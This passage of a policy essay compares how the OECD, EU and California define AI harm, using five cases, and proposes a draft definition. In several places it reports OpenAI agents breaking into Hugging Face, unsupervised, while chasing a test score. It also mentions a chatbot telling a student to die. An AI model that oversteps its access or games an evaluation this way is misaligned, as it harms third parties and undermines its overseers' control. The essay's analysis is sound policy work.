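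The bill has little chance in the present Congress. In November 2026 Casar said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be an important priority for the next Congress and might attract Republicans. The narrower bill would avoid the problem with deception, but it would still need to define recursive self-improvement, a phrase the current bill uses once without defining. AI already writes code and runs experiments for the companies that build it, so a usable definition would have to specify how much of that work people must still do.

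### Lines between countries

A ban in one country doesn't stop developers in another, so Sanders and Casar also want the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Such proposals are often called red lines, meaning limits that no developer anywhere may cross, whatever safeguards it offers.

The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with other technology leaders, have called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. A draft bill on data centres from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes their statement, which would keep the prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work can proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Their line could therefore move, unlike the one in the September bill, but it would be hard to say when it should because the statement includes no test for consensus or buy-in.

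The politics are also difficult. At the United Nations in September 2026, President Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". Roll Call also reports that Steinhauser had called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and China's President Xi, and that Representative Ro Khanna wanted an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

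Some markers of danger are easier for inspectors to verify than others. Inspectors could use a data centre's chips and electricity supply to estimate how much training it can do. But they would have to run a model to find out whether it can break into computers or help design a weapon, and a government that had such a model would be reluctant to give a rival's inspectors access to it.

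## What would a comprehensive definition need?

The easiest way to see what a comprehensive definition would need is to apply the existing ones to the same cases and look at where they disagree. Five cases cover most of the ground:

- OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to do well on an internal test, as Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported.
- Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die.
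- Google changed its search algorithms, and independent Turkish news outlets reportedly lost 60–80% of their traffic.
- A hiring tool gives lower scores to applicants with certain names.
- A company has an unreleased frontier model that could help a novice make a biological weapon.

The chatbot and the search change are both in the collection of incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues compared with company filings. The last two cases are hypothetical.

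### Five cases under four definitions

The OECD's definition of an incident requires an AI system to have led to harm. The EU's high-risk category depends mainly on what a system is for. California's "catastrophic risk" involves more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion of damage from certain kinds of conduct. The EU's "systemic risk" must be specific to the most advanced general-purpose models.

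| Case | OECD incident | EU high-risk system | California's catastrophic risk | EU systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Yes. An intrusion costs money to investigate, and financial loss counts as harm to property. | No. Testing a model's hacking skills is not a listed use. | Disputed. The attack was unsupervised, but it may not show a material risk of a far worse one. | Probably. Cyber offence by advanced models is one of the four risks that the EU's code names. |
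| Chatbot and student | Yes, if the message distressed the student. Psychological harm counts as harm to health. | No. Chatting with the public is not a listed use. | No. One student is far below the threshold. | No. A much weaker chatbot could produce the same message. |
| Turkish news outlets | Yes, if the search change caused the loss. Lost income counts as harm to property. | No. Ranking search results is not a listed use. | No. The case involves none of the conduct on the law's list. | No. The harm did not depend on a highly advanced general-purpose model. |
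| Hiring tool | Yes. The tool breaks laws that protect applicants' rights. | Yes. Evaluating job applicants is a listed use. | No. Losing a job offer is neither an injury nor damage to property. | No. Simple software can discriminate by name. |
| Unreleased model | No. It has harmed nobody yet, so it is a hazard. | No. Its developer has not given it a listed use. | Yes, if the risk is foreseeable and material. The law covers developing and storing a model. | Yes. Help with biological weapons is another of the four named risks. |

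No case has a yes in every column. The chatbot and the Turkish outlets have a yes only in the OECD column. The unreleased model has a yes in every column except those for the OECD and the EU's high-risk rules.

A text can exclude a case without being flawed. The high-risk category is meant to sort products by their use, so it need not cover a hacking test. But whether these cases count as harmful AI depends on which text a reader consults.

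### Which choices explain the disagreements

The verdicts on the unreleased model differ because an incident must already have happened, whereas California and the EU can act on a risk before harm occurs.

Whether this model counts as harmful also depends on which systems a law covers. California's SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). That is ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. A small model trained only on biology could be just as useful to a poisoner but fall outside the Californian law.

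The definitions classify the hiring tool differently because they cover different harms. The OECD and the EU count unfair treatment as a violation of rights, but California's definition does not cover it, however many applicants the tool rejects. California's definition also excludes the chatbot, but because the chatbot's harm is not severe enough.

Whether a definition covers the Turkish case depends on who it counts as harmed and what it counts as the cause. *Turkey's independent news websites face closure risk after Google changes* (Hayatsever and Erkoyun, 2025) cites a Reporters Without Borders estimate that the government influences about 90% of the country's media. If so, the public loses more when an independent outlet there closes than it would in a country with hundreds of others. A definition that counts only the outlets' lost income would miss most of the public's loss.

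The evidence on cause is weaker than the usual figure of 60–80% suggests. The Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Google accused of censoring independent media outlets in Turkey* quotes that figure from a post on X. Reuters Institute's *Turkey* (2026) more cautiously reports that algorithm updates between August 2024 and March 2025, particularly Google's, "were associated with" falls of up to 80%. The outlet Gazete Duvar closed in March 2025 and blamed both inflation and the algorithm changes. Google told Reuters that it would never manipulate search results to disadvantage a viewpoint. This denies intent, but a change made for another reason could have had the same effect.

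### What a full version has to specify

A comprehensive definition should cover any AI system or model, at any stage of development, and let particular laws narrow that scope. It should also count violations of rights as well as injuries and losses, since a hiring tool can violate an applicant's rights even if the applicant would not have got the job anyway.

#### The baseline

A finding that a system is harmful should state what the system was compared with. It is worth routinely comparing it both with no system at all and with a safer version that the company could reasonably have provided. For dangerous information, SB 53's comparison with sources other than foundation models is a useful refinement.

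#### The affected parties

The definition should include anyone with interests of their own, and count damage to other things through those who depend on them.

A comprehensive definition should also account for how vulnerable the affected party is. Gemini's message, for example, might have made one student laugh but put another's life at risk. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that a chatbot that agrees with everything poses a different danger to a user with psychosis than to other users. Some developers already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental illness, but they don't use this information when rating an incident's severity.

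#### Direct and indirect causes

Gomez and colleagues built a procedure for deciding which incidents need an international response, and tried it on ten cases. The assessor first judges whether AI was a cause and records how confident they are. Under this procedure, five cases needed an international response, two needed an alert, and three were discarded.

One of the discarded cases shows why "indirectly" needs a definition. OpenAI's systems had flagged a user's violent conversations, and the company allegedly did not alert the authorities before the user carried out a school shooting. Gomez and colleagues treat the AI system as a missed chance to detect the danger, not as a cause of the shooting. The OECD's reporting form, by contrast, has a category for failures to act. Either approach is defensible, but a full definition has to specify whether a failure to warn counts, and whether it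 matters that the company failed rather than the software.

#### Harm that accumulates

Suppose the hiring tool lowers the chance of an interview from 10% to 9% for people with certain names. An employer with 100 such applicants would interview nine of them instead of ten, a difference nobody could distinguish from chance. If 10,000 such employers used the tool, applicants with those names would get 10,000 fewer interviews.

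The OECD's definition allows, in principle, for small incidents to add up to a serious one, which Perset and Aranda say is why it includes the words "series of events". They don't say which incidents to add together. Gomez and colleagues propose combining those that share a root cause and occur within a set period, as the EU already requires of banks and other financial firms when their computer systems fail. Their main example is Grok, which at its peak produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. A person assessing one image at a time might rate each as moderate and never conclude that together they were severe.

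Even pooling doesn't work well when the harm has no clear start or end. Gomez and colleagues call such harms "standing conditions", and cite OpenAI's figure of around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week who show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Many of these users would have been ill without ChatGPT, so the figure doesn't show how many people it harmed. Measuring that would require comparing them with similar people who don't use a chatbot.

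Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring conditions like these the way financial firms monitor fraud, by measuring the normal level of losses and raising an alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. An alarm that responded only to changes would not go off for a chatbot that harmed the same large number of people every week, so their other suggestion, fixed limits for particular kinds of harm, is at least as important.

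#### Severity and reversibility

A definition should list the size of a harm and its reversibility as separate entries, because a large harm can be easy to undo and a small one can be permanent. If a clinic's AI agent deletes 10,000 scans that are backed up, the clinic loses an afternoon restoring them, but if it deletes ten scans that have no backup, some patients may lose the chance of a correct diagnosis.

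Gomez and colleagues divide reversibility into four steps: containing the problem, regaining control of the system, restoring the technical state, and restoring society to its earlier state. If model parameters are stolen, even containment may be impossible, since nobody can be sure of finding every copy.

Their test also exposed a weakness in severity scales. The Grok images and the psychological harm from chatbots each scored three out of five in several categories of harm, but neither reached four in any category, and the scale had no way of adding categories together. They still judged both cases severe once they had pooled the events, which suggests that the assessors relied partly on their own judgement instead of the written scale.

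#### Evidence before harm

Some events justify action before anyone is hurt. Under international health rules, a country has to report a single case of smallpox, whatever happens next. Gomez and colleagues want similar automatic triggers for AI, for instance when a model helps someone with a biological weapon or a thief copies its parameters. They give three conditions that together justify a trigger:

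- there is little time to intervene
- severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does
- no single organisation can see both the danger and the resulting harm

"Likely" is too strict for the worst cases. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a million deaths is unlikely to do so, but the expected number of deaths is 1,000. A better definition would lower the required probability as the harm becomes worse. The smallpox comparison also slightly overstates how conclusive AI testing is, because a laboratory can confirm smallpox, whereas the results of testing whether a model helps novices make weapons are much more open to dispute.

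### A draft

Put together, these requirements give something like this:

> An AI system does harm if its development, use or failure contributes to making someone worse off or violating their rights, compared with what would have happened without the system or with a safer version that was reasonably available. The contribution can be direct or through what people do with the system. "Someone" includes any being with interests and the groups, organisations and institutions that people depend on. Small harms with a common cause count together. A model or system is dangerous if tests or experience give good reason to expect it to contribute to serious harm in realistic conditions. Less certainty is needed when the harm would be more severe or harder to reverse.

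The draft uses "does harm" for what has happened and "dangerous" for what might, so one system can be either, both or neither. Here is how it handles the five cases, together with an ordinary translation app as a check on whether it covers too much:

| Case | Has it done harm? | Is it dangerous? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Yes, to Hugging Face | Yes. The agents have shown what they may do unsupervised. |
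| Chatbot and student | Yes, if the message distressed the student | It depends on how often such messages occur and who receives them. |
| Turkish news outlets | Yes, if the search change cut their traffic | Probably, if the loss weakens the country's independent press. |
| Hiring tool | Yes, including to applicants who would have failed anyway | Yes, if many employers use it. |
| Unreleased model | No | Yes, if it gives novices much more help than they could find elsewhere. |
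| Translation app | Now and then | Yes, on a literal reading |

The draft definition works reasonably well on four of the five cases. It also counts the Turkish outlets as harmed, as expected, but its test for harm is too broad. Without Google Search, the outlets would have had no search traffic to lose, so they were harmed only in comparison with the old ranking. But almost any change to a ranking moves some sites down. If a shop that sells fake cancer cures drops from the first page of results to the tenth, its owner is also worse off, so under the draft Google has harmed him.

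One could accept this and say that the harm was justified. That would be adequate for a register of incidents, but a law that imposed penalties would need to add Feinberg's condition that someone has been wronged. Applying that condition would require a view of what a search engine owes to the sites it lists, a hard question that a general definition of harm cannot settle.

The translation app is a more serious problem for the draft definition. Suppose it has 100 million users, and one in a million uses it each year to commit a serious fraud. That makes 100 frauds a year, which is good reason to expect the app to contribute to serious harm. The app therefore counts as dangerous under the draft, and by the same reasoning so does the telephone.

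The mistake is the word "contribute". If 95 of those swindlers would otherwise have used a dictionary or a bilingual accomplice, the app is responsible for an increase of five. The last sentence of the draft should therefore refer to a system that would *add materially* to serious harm, beyond what people could do without AI of the same kind. This wording also better fits the unreleased model, which is dangerous because of the extra help it gives.

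But somebody still has to decide whether five frauds among 100 million users are material. The draft definition also deliberately doesn't weigh benefits, such as the app letting patients talk to foreign doctors. A system that does some harm may still be well worth having, and people can only judge that if the harm is recorded. So being "dangerous" under this definition can't be enough to justify a ban.

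### The case against one definition

Undefined terms like "materially" are one reason to doubt that a single definition is worth having. If each user has to decide separately what these terms mean, users may agree only on the definition's wording.

CSET designed its framework to set out the elements of an AI harm "without imposing a single interpretation", so users can add new categories of harm to suit their interests and data. CSET has left severity and the spread of harm to later versions. A researcher studying how chatbots upset teenagers can therefore begin without first deciding how severe distress is compared with a broken arm.

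*Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety* (Kennedy and Vargas Campos, 2024) argues that a general list of harms can't be applied unchanged in a school or a hospital, because the norms of such places affect what counts as harm and how bad it is. The paper borrows this idea from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who studied how communities adapt human rights and make them their own, rather than just receiving a translation.

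Their example is false information in education. In society generally, the harm is that people come to believe false things. In a school, a pupil may also fail a class because an AI system taught her something wrong or marked her work badly. She may trust her teacher less, and the teacher will probably get the blame for the software's mistake. Privacy also differs in schools, which watch their pupils more closely than most adults would tolerate. But pupils also need the freedom to make mistakes in front of one another. Software that reports how long each pupil spent on a task may damage that freedom, which a general privacy rule doesn't protect.

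This is persuasive about schools, although the example comes from educational theory rather than from the teachers and pupils whose participation the method is supposed to depend on. Kennedy and Vargas Campos admit that the work is expensive and that some communities have good reason to be wary of researchers. They also say that local lists don't replace general ones, which remain useful for law and policy. They therefore disagree with supporters of a shared definition less than it first appears.

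Lawyers have a different objection, which is that a company needs to know whether a rule applies to it, and courts could spend years deciding what "a safer version that was reasonably available" means. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review some of the law's terms every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to recommend changes. The draft would do badly on three criteria the department has to consider: whether a developer can tell before training a model that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the answer.

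The department's review covers only the terms that determine who is regulated, such as "frontier model", and leaves out "catastrophic risk". This may be because computing power and revenue are much easier to verify than the probability of a disaster, but it means the law's description of the harm will be reviewed less regularly than its description of the companies.

Narrow wording also has drawbacks. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a security breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, but falls far below California's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion. They find the EU's broader wording hard to use because a developer would have to identify every duty in EU law that protects fundamental rights before it could tell whether an incident had infringed one. They prefer the EU's rules for financial firms, which combine several modest and measurable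 thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients, a disruption of more than 24 hours or costs above €100,000. These thresholds are still arbitrary, but a firm can check them on the day of an incident.

### The case for a shared core

Without some common terms, researchers can't combine their results. Gomez and colleagues note that OpenAI has published figures on users with "risk factors" for mental illness, while Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations for "disempowerment potential". These concepts overlap but differ, so readers can't tell from the figures whose chatbot is safer or whether the problem is growing across the industry. Banks had a similar problem with losses from fraud and failed systems, which they could monitor properly only after agreeing on categories.

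The OECD makes the same argument for governments. It also says that complete definitions "should capture all aspects of harm", but its own definition does not, because it leaves severity for each country to decide.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a broad definition of AI safety research that covers any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. This includes work on bias, privacy and false information as well as weapons and loss of control. They think most researchers would agree if asked, but that many act as if the field dealt only with catastrophes from future systems, or only with problems that engineers can solve.

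They ask which meaning of "AI safety" would be most useful, judging it by whether it explains what existing research in the field has in common and whether it helps to reduce harm.

The paper makes a good case for its first aim. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb instructions because both were in the text they learned from. Much of the technical work, such as making models resist manipulation, applies to both. The Hugging Face break-in, which happened after the paper was written, fits this view well. It was an ordinary computer crime with an identifiable victim, and also some of the best evidence so far on how a company could lose control of its agents, so a field that studied only one of these problems would have missed half of the case.

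The argument about reducing harm is weaker. Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. One chooses projects purely by how much harm they are likely to prevent, one considers only future catastrophes, and one uses only engineering methods. They conclude that the first would prevent the most harm. But this is nearly true by construction, because a community that can pick the best projects from the whole list will do at least as well as one that must pick from part of it. In practice nobody can estimate these benefits accurately, and funders may come to favour harms that are easy to measure. A separate field for catastrophes might then protect work that would otherwise lose funding.

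They consider a version of this worry and reply that work on catastrophes would still come first if it prevented the most harm, but that its priority would have to be justified. They suspect it would not come first. Whether they are right depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which can't be determined from the definition.

Their account also doesn't define harm. It assumes that people can recognise and measure a harmful outcome, which the Turkish case puts in doubt. And it leaves out some complaints about AI that have little to do with harm, for instance that a company has acquired power over people without any right to it, even if it uses that power well.

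Their practical advice is more convincing. They want AI companies to merge their "ethics" and "safety" teams, and researchers on both sides to publish in the same places. The *International AI Safety Report* moved in the opposite direction in 2026 when it dropped bias and privacy, though a report, unlike a field, has to limit its scope.

On balance, it would be better to share a set of entries but keep separate thresholds. Anyone recording a case would state who was worse off and compared with what, how the AI system contributed, which similar events belong with the case, how severe and reversible the harm was and, if no harm had happened yet, what evidence of danger there was. Each law or register would apply its own test to that record. For the hiring tool, an EU inspector would look at what the tool is for, and a register's staff would look for an applicant who was treated unfairly. The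 Texas attorney general would also need evidence of intent, because the Texas law depends on it. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their procedure because it is rarely known at the start. Health officials likewise have to report an outbreak whether or not someone caused it deliberately.

However, if dozens of governments and companies use the same form, they will all repeat any mistake in it. If its list of affected parties had no box for animals, for example, no country using the form would record the harm to the poultry company's crowded hens. At least for this entry, the form should let people write in their own answer instead of choosing from a fixed list.
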